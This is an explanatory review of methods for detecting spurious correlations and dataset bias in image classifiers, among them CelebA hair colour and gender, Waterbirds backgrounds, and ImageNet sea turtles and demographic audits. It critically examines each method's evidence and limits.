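A control classifier shows whether an audit can detect a feature someone already has in mind. If nobody suspects the right feature, a list of ordinary concepts can miss the shortcut entirely, as the hospital-tag experiments showed. Some newer methods therefore take candidate concepts from the trained network. In *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026) extract concepts from a classifier's activations and rank them by their role in its mistakes. They tested this on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits where hair colour is closely linked to gender.

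### The hair-colour task

CelebA has about 200,000 pictures, each with 40 yes-or-no labels such as "smiling", "wavy hair" and "male". The "male" label records perceived gender. Researchers often train a network to label each person blond or not blond, then check whether it does equally well for men and women.

Only about 6% of the CelebA pictures labeled "blond" show men. Roughly 15% of all the pictures have that label, but blond men make up just 0.85% of the 162,770 training pictures, or about 1,400, according to *Learning to Split for Automatic Bias Detection* (2022). The test split has 180 pictures of blond men and 9,767 of women who are not blond, so a classifier's mistakes on blond men barely change its overall accuracy.

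Vitry and colleagues used a version of the training data in which hair colour and gender correlated at 0.95. Their ResNet-50 classified 95.3% of the test pictures correctly, but its worst-group accuracy was 43.4%. If the worst group is the blond men, the network classified about 78 of the 180 correctly.

A general model can recognise blond men almost as well as blond women. *SpurLens* (2025) asked Qwen2-VL, which answers questions about pictures, whether each person had blond hair. The answer was yes for 96.6% of the blond men and 98.3% of the blond women. The model also labelled as blond 18% of the other men and 25% of the other women.

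### From mistakes to suspected concepts

The method works on a finished network, without retraining it. The auditor needs a set of pictures with the correct class labels, but no labels for gender or any other suspected feature. For each class, the procedure is:

1. Collect the pictures that the network assigns to the class, and cut them into patches about 50 pixels wide.
2. Run the patches through the network and record the activations at the last hidden layer. Factor these into ten concepts.
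3. Take each picture that the network got wrong and shift its activation one step in the direction that reduces the error.
4. Check which concepts the step added or removed.

The second step uses non-negative matrix factorisation. The activations form a table A, with a row for each patch and a column for each unit. The factorisation approximates it as

A ≈ U × Wᵀ

where each column of W is a concept vector and U records how much of each concept every patch contains. Neither table has negative entries, so a patch is a sum of concepts and one concept can never cancel another.

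The third step changes the activation a to

a′ = a − d × ∇L(a)

where L is the penalty for the error and d is the length of the step. The network itself stays fixed.

Vitry and colleagues argue that a blond person whom the network misses does have blond hair, so what the network lacked was probably something that usually accompanies it. Correcting the mistake should add that feature. If the network wrongly calls someone blond, the same feature was probably present, and correcting the mistake should remove it. The bias score averages the two effects:

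bias score = ½ × (E_missed + E_false)

E_missed is the share of missed pictures in which the concept is active after the step, minus the share in which it was active before. E_false is the share of false alarms in which the concept was active before the step, minus the share in which it still is. With invented numbers:

| Concept | Active in missed blond people, before and after | Active in people wrongly called blond, before and after | Bias score |
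|---|---|---|---|
| Long hair | 10%, 80% | 75%, 15% | 0.65 |
| Blond colour | 70%, 85% | 30%, 15% | 0.15 |

The researchers flag any concept that scores above 0.55, so they would flag long hair here but not blond colour.

At the last hidden layer, the correction step for a missed blond person always points the same way and varies only in length, for the same reason that a single CAV can only score 0 or 1 there. Vitry and colleagues set d to 20,000 because the score became more reliable as the step grew. If a step that long swamps the original activation, the activations for all the missed pictures end up much the same. The score then mainly reflects whether a concept that the network favours was absent from the misses and present in the false alarms. A favoured concept that was active in half of each group would score about 0.5, not far below the threshold.

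The method can also flag a feature as spurious when it really does indicate the class. *SpurLens* reports that CelebA's hair labels are noisy, and that where Qwen2-VL disagreed with them, even people often couldn't tell the true colour. If many of the "missed" blond people have light brown hair, correcting those mistakes would add blond colour, and the bias score would flag blond colour itself as possibly spurious.

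### Backgrounds in one dataset, hair and make-up in the other

Vitry and colleagues first checked the method on Waterbirds, where the known shortcut is the land or water behind each bird. Concepts that scored above 0.55 mostly came from the background. An automatic labelling program described the patches for one landbird concept as "bamboo" and those for a waterbird concept as "wave" and "sea". An autumn leaves concept appeared in about half of the training runs and sometimes included a bird's wing with leaf-like camouflage.

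In CelebA, the flagged concepts were harder to interpret. The patches for a common "blond" concept showed hair, and the researchers thought the concept represented the hair's shape and length more than its colour. The "not blond" concepts included dark hair, lips and facial hair, eyes with make-up, foreheads and dark backgrounds.

These are averages over ten networks for each dataset:

| | Waterbirds | CelebA |
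|---|---|---|
| Concepts flagged per network | 4.3 | 3.2 |
| Correlation of flagged concepts with background or gender | 0.389 | 0.163 |
| Correlation of the other concepts | 0.154 | 0.124 |
| Worst-group accuracy, original network | 45.9% | 43.4% |
| Worst-group accuracy, flagged concepts suppressed | 63.8% | 53.8% |
| Worst-group accuracy, random concepts suppressed | 43.7% | 45.4% |

In CelebA, no concept had a correlation with gender above 0.4. At a correlation of 0.163, the gender label accounts for less than 3% of the variation in whether a concept is active. The flagged concepts correlated only slightly more strongly with gender than the rest did, although the difference was statistically significant.

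The researchers chose the 0.55 threshold partly by looking at Waterbirds, so its success there is unsurprising. CelebA is a fairer test because they reused the settings unchanged.

They also tested the method on networks trained on coloured handwritten digits, including some networks for which the digits' colour was unrelated to the number. In those networks, the method still flagged an average of 1.4 concepts per network with one set of audit pictures and 2.1 with another. The flagged concepts had almost no correlation with colour, and none scored above 0.7. A higher threshold would avoid these false alarms but could miss real shortcuts.

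### Suppressing concepts as a check

To test whether the network relies on the flagged concepts, Vitry and colleagues subtracted them from each activation, rescaled the result to the activation's original length and had the network classify it. Worst-group accuracy rose by 17.9 percentage points on Waterbirds and 10.4 on CelebA. On CelebA, overall accuracy fell only from 95.3% to 94.9%. If the worst group is the blond men, the network classified about 19 more of them correctly.

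Removing an equal number of random concepts provides a comparison, but the CelebA results are too noisy to support a firm conclusion. The reported uncertainty is 4.1 points for the flagged concepts and 17.9 for the random ones, so the 8.4-point difference between them could be chance. For Waterbirds, the difference is 20.1 points, with uncertainties of 4.0 and 8.5, which is better evidence that the flagged concepts matter.

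Much of the problem remains after suppression. Methods that retrain the network using gender labels reach 81% to 89% on CelebA's worst group, compared with 53.8% here. The network may use features that the method did not flag, or the flagged vectors may capture only part of the features they represent.

Suppression can also fail when the concept is correct. On the coloured digits, removing the flagged concepts lowered worst-group accuracy in all three versions of the test, in one case from 31.2% to 15.0%. Removing random concepts lowered it even more. The researchers suggest that colour and shape were so entangled that removing one also removed part of the other. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* describes the same risk for other methods that remove a direction from the activations.

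An auditor without gender labels could not calculate worst-group accuracy. They could still use hair-colour labels to calculate accuracy on the worse of the two classes, which rose from 81.3% to 86.4%. That rise would suggest an improvement, but the auditor could not tell which groups had benefited.

### Hair length as a stand-in for gender

A proxy is a feature that a model uses in place of another feature correlated with it. If the network relies on long hair to recognise blond people, it will miss many blond men because most of them have short hair. It will also tend to miss blond women with short hair, and do better on blond men with long hair. An audit that only compares men with women would show that the network misses blond men more often, but not that it tends to miss short-haired blond women.

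Hair colour in CelebA correlates with other features of hair. *Decompose-and-Compose* (2024) reports that 46% of the blond people have wavy hair, compared with 29% of the others. CelebA has no label for hair length, but the researchers saw by eye that short hair was more common among people who were not blond. *DDB* (2025), which balances the data with an image generator, treats hair length and shape as a spurious correlation alongside gender, and adds pictures of people with short, straight blond hair.

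Balancing the number of blond men and women might not remove this second correlation. If blond women had longer hair than other women, length would still help predict colour. The right fix therefore depends on which feature the network uses, even though it makes the same errors on blond men either way.

Other research also points to features missing from CelebA's labels. Serianni, Zhu and colleagues (*Attention IoU*, 2025) compared heat maps for different attributes. Blond hair and wavy hair have similar correlations with the "male" label, but the map for blond hair was closer to the map for "male". They conclude that the labels alone do not explain the connection between blond hair and "male". Hair length could explain it, but a heat map cannot separate hair length from hair colour.

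An earlier method, from *Discover the Unknown Biased Attribute of an Image Classifier* (2021), searched for unknown biases in a gender classifier. One direction it found changed baldness in pictures of men and hair length in pictures of women. The researchers had to interpret this direction themselves, and they treated the two changes as a single attribute, "bald or hair length".

Vitry and colleagues' network may not rely on hair length. The patches for the "blond" concept come from pictures that the network labelled blond, so they show blond colour as well as long hair. The researchers also suppressed all the flagged concepts together, so the gain may have come from the others. A more direct test would shorten the hair in portraits without changing its colour or the face, and separately change the face without changing the hair. If only the first edit lowered the "blond" logit, hair length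 would be the better explanation.

The method may also explain the weak correlation with gender, because a patch 50 pixels wide can show lips or a strand of hair but not a whole face. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* notes that people judge gender from many features together, including beard, hairstyle, chin, eyebrows and make-up. Vitry and colleagues agree that their patches could not represent this combination as one concept. For the same reason, a patch-based audit of the ping-pong class would probably find red shirts more easily than perceived race, whichever of the two the network used.

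### Two systems that describe their suspicions

Two systems from 2025 describe suspected biases in words instead of returning vectors and patches. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) needs only the classifier, with no pictures or labels. A language model fills the blanks in a sentence such as "a picture of a … with …", an image generator draws the result, and the classifier scores the picture. The system adjusts the words until the generated pictures strongly activate the chosen class. A chatbot then captions 50 of these pictures, and a second copy of the chatbot uses the captions to write a report on possible biases.

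For CelebA's "blond" class, DEXTER found four words: "woman", "person", "head" and "girl". Two of them name gender directly, which Vitry and colleagues' patches could not do. But the image generator may draw many women with long blond hair, in which case "woman" would raise the "blond" score even if the classifier responded only to hair. Carnemolla and colleagues found that a misleading starting word hardly distorted the results, but that test does not cover what the generator adds to a picture when the word is "woman".

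The words still helped find the neglected group. Carnemolla and colleagues used them to sort the training pictures into groups, then retrained the classifier to do well on the group with the lowest accuracy. Accuracy on the worst group was 91.3%, compared with 47.7% after ordinary training and 90.0% when the retraining used the true group labels.

DEXTER's written reports were tested on two classifiers that distinguish people aged 20–29 from people aged 50–59. One was trained on balanced data, and the other on data with too many men in the younger group and too many women in the older one. DEXTER wrote a report on each age group for both classifiers. The reports on the first classifier found no significant bias overall, while those on the second flagged possible bias.

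But each report listed the planted bias as only one of several suspicions. The report on the younger group began with skin tone and facial features before mentioning a "slight focus on the overrepresentation of male subjects". The report on the older group listed youthful features, light skin and serious expressions as well as the large number of women. The caption instructions may have contributed, since they asked for a person's ethnicity and age but not gender.

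One hundred online workers rated how well the reports identified the presence or absence of bias, and the average ratings were between 3.9 and 4.2 out of 5. But the workers already knew which bias the researchers had planted, so they only had to find it in the text. An auditor would have to work out which suspicion was right. Four reports are also too few to estimate how often DEXTER reports a bias that isn't there.

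In a check on 30 ImageNet classes, the researchers took the main visual cue from each report and added it to the instructions for the image generator. The share of pictures that the classifier assigned to the right class rose from 65% to 81% on average. It rose in 20 classes, stayed the same in seven and fell in three. The largest fall was for "rifle", where the suggested cue was people in dark clothing. Most of the cues therefore help the classifier recognise the class, but a genuine part of the object would help too.

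The agent that Li and colleagues built runs such experiments before it reaches a conclusion. It proposes a feature, generates or edits pictures to test it, and measures the change in the classifier's score. It then makes ten new pictures that should score high and ten that should score low. If the scores of the two sets do not differ enough, it revises its explanation and starts again. In one case, the agent first concluded that a teddy-bear detector gave higher scores to pictures with educational settings, but the check suggested that interaction with a child affected the score more. Most runs ended after two to four rounds, and ten rounds cost about $3.

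For the 130 classifiers with planted reliance, a language model compared the agent's descriptions with those of three simpler methods. When the reliance was strong, the model judged the agent's description closer to the truth 59% to 62% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The advantage was modest, and the classifiers were fairly simple. Each combined an object detector with a second program that lowered the score if a particular feature was absent, whereas a trained network may use many features to different degrees.

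The agent had more trouble when a classifier depended on two features. It identified both features in four of the five classifiers that required both, but in only one of the five where either was enough. One classifier in the second group responded to benches that were wooden or on a beach, but the agent described them as traditional park benches in natural settings. When a single feature explains many of the high scores, the agent has little reason to look for another.

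Li and colleagues also used the agent on two widely used models and checked its findings on real photographs. YOLOv8, which detects objects for self-driving cars, gave pedestrians an average score of 0.49 with a crosswalk present and 0.07 without one. The other model, CLIP, showed a much smaller difference for wine glasses, with scores of 0.21 and 0.20. The two sets of photographs could differ in other ways, so even the large gap for pedestrians does not prove that the crosswalk raised the score.

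Image generators are a particular problem for questions about gender because their own bias can hide a detector's. When Li and colleagues prompted their generator for "a person wearing a tie", it almost always produced a man. An agent that never prompts for a woman might not detect that a tie detector responds to men. In a test with such a detector, the agent found the right answer at every level of bias in the generator, but needed more rounds when the generator mostly produced men.

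### Missing mistakes and human judgement

Vitry and colleagues' method learns only from errors, so it works poorly when the network makes few of them. If the audit pictures contain the same spurious correlation as the training data, the most informative errors are rare, because they come from pictures that break the pattern. An auditor may have to collect pictures of short-haired blond people, which requires already suspecting that hair length matters.

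The method can also miss a shortcut even when there are many errors. In the coloured digits, nines were usually grey, but the method flagged no concept for nine in any of the ten runs. The researchers suggest that the network treated grey as the default and did not encode it strongly. The factorisation cannot produce a concept for a feature that the network recognises only by the absence of others.

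A person also has to decide which of the proposed concepts are spurious. *S²COPE* (2026) generates descriptions of visual concepts and was tested on photographs of skin lesions, where coloured calibration patches often appear beside benign lesions. Its concepts included "orange circular marker", although it was given no information about the patches. But the researchers relied on labels showing which pictures contained a patch when they chose concepts for filtering the training data. After filtering and retraining, adding a patch still caused errors on 59.9% of the malignant lesions that the model had previously classified correctly, down from 74.9%.

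*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) tries to replace this judgement with a rule. A feature is spurious if the model relies on it even though it rarely appears with the class in unbiased data. The paper reports examples for the ImageNet classes "freight car" and "hummingbird". The rule requires unbiased data because, in a biased dataset, a background that appears in almost every picture of a class would count as a normal part of that class.

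## Sea turtles on beaches: measuring the dataset directly

Labels for backgrounds, clothing or hair length would answer many questions about a dataset, but few datasets have them. *ConceptScope* (Choi and Lim, 2025) estimates such labels automatically. It finds that about 75% of ImageNet's pictures of leatherback sea turtles show a beach, while only 15% show the animal underwater. Leatherbacks spend almost their whole lives at sea, but the females are easiest to photograph when they come ashore to lay eggs, so the association probably comes from how people take the pictures.

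This claim is about the data, so testing it does not require a classifier that recognises turtles. Vitry and colleagues extract concepts from the classifier they are auditing. Choi and Lim instead apply one fixed model to the pictures, so they can describe a dataset before anyone trains a classifier on it.

### A dictionary of visual concepts

The fixed model is CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions from the internet. CLIP divides each picture into a 16-by-16 grid of patches, and the layer that Choi and Lim use produces 1,024 numbers for each patch. Each number is hard to interpret on its own because the unit that produces it often responds to several unrelated things.

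A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites such a list of numbers in a more readable form. It turns the 1,024 numbers into a much longer list, here 32,768 numbers, and then tries to reconstruct the original from it. Training reduces the sum of two penalties:

penalty = reconstruction error + λ × total activity in the long list

The second term pushes most of the 32,768 numbers to zero. Because only a few are left to describe each patch, each number tends to represent one recognisable thing, such as sand or a turtle's shell. Choi and Lim trained the autoencoder on ImageNet's training pictures without their labels.

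The researchers then discarded many entries, either because they never responded strongly to any picture or because they responded to too many, which left 3,103 concepts. The chatbot GPT-4o named each concept based on the five pictures that activated it most, at a total cost of about $7. The names help people read the results but are not used in the calculations.

### Separating the turtle from the beach

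A turtle's shell and a beach may both be common in the turtle pictures, but only the shell helps define the class. To separate the two kinds of concept, Choi and Lim take 128 pictures of a class and the 20 concepts that are strongest in it. For each concept, they hide the part of the picture where it appears, then do the reverse and keep only that part. Each time, they measure s, CLIP's similarity between the picture and the name of the class:

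necessity = average of s(whole picture) ÷ s(picture without the concept)

sufficiency = average of s(only the concept) ÷ s(whole picture)

The alignment score is the average of necessity and sufficiency. In an example from the class "freight car", the whole picture has a similarity of 0.25. Hiding the train lowers it to 0.20, which gives a necessity of 1.25. Keeping only the train raises it to 0.27, which gives a sufficiency of 1.08. The alignment score is therefore about 1.17. Hiding the railway tracks or the graffiti hardly changes the similarity, and keeping only one of them lowers it.

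A concept counts as a target, meaning that it helps define the class, if

alignment score ≥ mean + α × standard deviation

where the mean and standard deviation cover the concepts of that class and α sets how strict the test is. All other concepts are context. Choi and Lim then calculate each context concept's strength, which is its average activation over the pictures of the class. They call it a bias if

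strength ≥ mean + standard deviation

this time over the context concepts of the same class. In the datasets they examined, classes had an average of 2.45 bias concepts.

### How accurate the labels are

Choi and Lim tested the concepts on six datasets that people had already labelled. They compared them with captions from LLaVA-NeXT, a model that describes pictures in words. The F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect method, combines precision (the share of detections that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases that the method finds).

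| Dataset | What the labels describe | Concepts, F1 | Captions, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 | objects | 0.83 | 0.61 |
| CelebA | hair, accessories and other facial attributes | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| Waterbirds | backgrounds | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| Stanford40 | actions | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| DTD | textures | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| RAF-DB | emotions | 0.55 | 0.45 |

The captions often missed a feature because they were too general, for example calling blond hair "light-colored". But the concepts had an advantage because the researchers used labelled training pictures to choose the best concept and cut-off for each attribute. Nobody has such labels for the turtles' surroundings. None of the six tests covered skin tone or perceived race.

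For Waterbirds backgrounds, precision was 0.81 and recall 0.77, which gives a rough idea of the error in the turtle figure. If both applied to beaches, the true share would be 75% × 0.81 ÷ 0.77, or about 79%. This is close to the measured 75% because the false detections and the missed beaches nearly cancel out. A different cut-off could shift the estimate further. Checking 100 randomly chosen turtle pictures by hand would give the share to within about 8 or 9 percentage points.

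### From known biases to new ones

Choi and Lim first tested whether their method could find the link between birds and backgrounds in Waterbirds. For each bias concept in each class, they retrieved the ten test pictures that activated it most. All of these pictures had the expected background.

Two older methods also scored 100%, and guessing would be right half the time because half of the test pictures have a water background. NICO++ is a harder test because it has six kinds of background, so guessing would be right only about 17% of the time. ConceptScope scored 73% to 74% on NICO++, compared with 60% to 67% for the best older method. Unlike the older methods, ConceptScope does not require training a classifier and studying its mistakes. But the test covers only the ten strongest pictures, so it does not show whether ConceptScope estimates a share such as 75% correctly, or how many harmless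 concepts it labels as biases.

The researchers then looked for associations that nobody had labelled. In ImageNet, they found necklaces on mannequins, gymnastics competitions in pictures of balance beams, and dog shows in pictures of certain breeds. In SUN397, a collection of scenes, ice rinks were associated with New York City.

The ImageNet class "bridegroom" had a bias concept that GPT-4o named "East Asian cultural". GPT-4o based the name on five pictures, so the concept could represent clothing, decorations or the people themselves. It does not measure how many grooms of each perceived race the class contains. *Towards Fairer Datasets* also describes the pictures in a closely related ImageNet category, recently married men, as culturally biased, but does not specify the culture.

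Choi and Lim also tested whether such associations affect classifiers. They divided ImageNet's test images into four groups, by whether the target and bias concepts were each strong or weak, and ran 34 classifiers on them. Accuracy was highest when both concepts were strong and lower when only the target was strong, as might be the case for a clearly visible turtle away from the beach. This suggests that the classifiers rely on context, but the groups contain different photographs, and unusual settings may come with unusual poses or lighting. Pasting the same turtles onto beaches and into open water would be a better test.

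### When CLIP has the same shortcut

CLIP's similarity scores determine which concepts count as targets, and CLIP may itself rely on backgrounds. If it does, the method could treat a beach as a defining feature of turtles and never test it for bias.

Choi and Lim tested this with albatrosses, which usually appear over the sea. They cut the birds out of 100 pictures and pasted them onto ocean and forest backgrounds. The CLIP similarity between the pictures and the word "albatross" was slightly higher with the ocean background (0.281) than with the forest (0.252). Even so, in the ocean pictures, the alignment score was 1.05 for "seabird" and 0.83 for "ocean". These scores are close to the averages across their datasets, 1.01 for target concepts and 0.87 for context concepts, so the method correctly treated the ocean as context.

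They argue that the score is robust because it uses relative changes in similarity. Dividing one similarity by another does cancel any preference that affects both versions of a picture equally. But a shortcut makes the similarity fall when the background disappears, which is what necessity measures. Changing the background from ocean to forest gives a ratio of 0.281 ÷ 0.252, or 1.12, not far below the 1.25 for the freight train. The ocean probably failed the test because CLIP gives a picture of water alone a low similarity to an albatross. A background that is strongly associated with the object could pass.

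The researchers also repeated the classification with three versions of CLIP trained on different data. The versions agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.875, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. This makes an error specific to one version less likely, but all three learned from internet pictures and captions, so they could all rely on the same shortcut.

Evidence suggests that CLIP models learn associations from such data. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) studied a collection of 400 million captioned pictures that developers have used to train versions of CLIP. For thousands of words, such as names of occupations, it compared the share of women in the matching pictures with CLIP's association between the word and women. A straight-line fit from the data explained 57% to 71% of the variation in one CLIP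 model's gender bias, depending on the pictures used to test the model. The results for race were inconclusive because too few of the pictures captioned with these words showed people who were not white.

The risk is greater for "ping-pong ball" than for albatrosses. A small white ball may fill less than one patch, and Choi and Lim report that their method locates small objects less well. CLIP might score a picture of a player with a bat as more similar to "ping-pong ball" than a picture of the ball alone. The player would then count as a target, and the method would not report an association with players, whatever their perceived race.

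The cut-off for targets is also relative to the class. With α at zero, any concept with an above-average alignment score counts as a target, even if all the scores are low. On ImageNet, α values of 0 and 1 separated the scores about equally well, so there is little basis in the data for choosing how strict the cut-off should be.

### A threshold within one class

Choi and Lim describe a bias as a context concept that correlates strongly with a particular class. Unlike the association ratio for basketball, however, their formula compares a concept only with other concepts in the same class, not with its own frequency in other classes.

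An example with invented strengths shows how the two can disagree:

| Context concept | Strength in turtle pictures | Strength in other classes | Ratio | Called a bias? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sand | 0.10 | 0.005 | 20 | yes |
| Sky | 0.09 | 0.09 | 1 | yes |
| Underwater | 0.02 | 0.002 | 10 | no |
| Onlookers | 0.01 | 0.001 | 10 | no |
| Rocks | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | no |
| Plants | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.5 | no |

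The mean strength in the turtle pictures is 0.04 and the standard deviation is 0.039, so the cut-off is about 0.079. The method flags the sky, although sky is just as common in the other pictures and would not help a classifier recognise turtles. The method misses the onlookers, who are ten times as common in the turtle pictures as in the others.

Discarding concepts that are very common across ImageNet removes some cases, such as the sky, but not the onlookers. The problem does not arise in Waterbirds, which has only two classes, with opposite backgrounds, so whatever is common in one is rare in the other. An average of 2.45 biases per class is also weak evidence that ImageNet is biased, because when most concepts are nearly absent from a class, a few common ones will exceed the cut-off even if the pictures are varied.

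An auditor could also calculate the ratio easily, because the method already measures every concept's strength in every class. The most useful comparison for leatherbacks would be with loggerhead turtles, which have their own ImageNet class. If loggerheads also appear mostly on beaches, sand would not help tell the two apart.

### Counting the people in ImageNet

Several audits have counted people in ImageNet, and some of their results cover sport. The last column gives the corresponding figure for all the classes or categories that each audit examined:

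| Category | Result | Who or what assigned the labels | Overall figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ballplayer (baseball) | 93.5% of faces male | a face-analysis model | 58.4% |
| Rugby ball | 92.0% of faces male | a face-analysis model | 58.4% |
| Basketball player | dark skin in 34.5% of pictures | online workers | 6.2% |

The first two results come from Dulhanty and Wong, who published percentages only for the most skewed classes. Neither "basketball" nor "ping-pong ball" is among the twelve most male classes.

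The gender-labelling model's errors could distort the results for some sports. On a test set of politicians' portraits, it labelled every man correctly but only 69% of the darker-skinned women. In a class with 100 darker-skinned men and 100 darker-skinned women, it would therefore count about 131 men and 69 women, making the women's share about 35% instead of 50%.

Another audit, *Large image datasets* (2020), shows how much such counts depend on the model. Its main face-analysis model found 73,746 men and 26,840 women in ImageNet, or 27% women, compared with the 42% Dulhanty and Wong had reported. The number of people per class had a correlation of 0.97 between this model and the one Dulhanty and Wong used, but the correlation for each class's gender skew was only 0.72. The audit also found that people pictured with harps, cellos and flutes were more often women, while those with drums,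 trumpets and trombones were more often men.

The figure for basketball players comes from *Towards Fairer Datasets*, which used people instead of a model to label pictures. Workers recorded skin colour as light, medium or dark in 100 random pictures from each of 139 categories of people, and at least two had to agree on each label. With 100 pictures, the standard error of the 34.5% is about 5 points, so the difference from the 6.2% average is far too large to be due to chance.

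This supports Stock and Cisse's suggestion that Black people are more common in basketball pictures than elsewhere, but does not prove it for the classifier they studied. "Basketball player" is a category in the larger ImageNet release, not one of the 1,000 classes, and dark skin is not the same label as perceived race.

Girrbach and colleagues labeled perceived race for about 200 million people in their collection. They trained a classifier on pictures where three other models agreed, using seven groups and the label "unclear". Two people then checked 648 pictures. The classifier's agreement with them, measured by kappa, averaged 0.638, and their agreement with each other was only 0.654. The two people often disagreed about who looked East Asian and who looked Southeast Asian. A more accurate classifier would not remove this uncertainty, because the people also disagree.

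To find topics associated with each group, the researchers trained sparse autoencoders on automatic descriptions of the people. They ranked the topics by

PMI = log [P(group and topic) ÷ (P(group) × P(topic))]

This measure is zero when the group and the topic occur together as often as chance would predict, so unlike ConceptScope's threshold, it includes a comparison with the rest of the data. Basketball was among the topics most associated with Black men. For East Asian men, the summary lists martial arts, video games and comics, but not table tennis. That omission is only weak evidence against an association with ping-pong, because the summary condenses 20 topics into five and the collection is not ImageNet. Counting the same way in ImageNet's "ping-pong ball" pictures would test the claim directly.

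### Removing the coloured patches

Once a measurement reveals an association, developers can change the data, as *S²COPE* does by filtering skin-lesion pictures. Its model writes 16 descriptions of each picture, CLIP scores how well each description distinguishes that picture from others, and the model learns to write more like the highest-scoring ones. Although the model was trained only on photographs of plants and animals, it still described the coloured patches in the skin-lesion pictures.

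To repair the data, they grouped the concepts and kept the ten groups that best identified pictures from a collection known to contain patches. They then removed the 6,463 training pictures that matched these concepts most strongly and retrained a simple classifier, which reduced patch-induced errors from 74.9% to 59.9%.

The filter missed some pictures, which may partly explain why so many errors remain. About 95.5% of the pictures it removed came from the patch collection, but it removed 83.4% of that collection. This implies that about 1,200 of the collection's pictures stayed in the training data.

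The improvement may have a second cause. The removed pictures were almost all benign, so malignant lesions made up a larger share of the remaining data. That alone could make a classifier less likely to predict "benign", whether or not a picture contains a patch. To separate the two effects, the researchers could remove the same number of patch-free benign pictures and measure the errors again.
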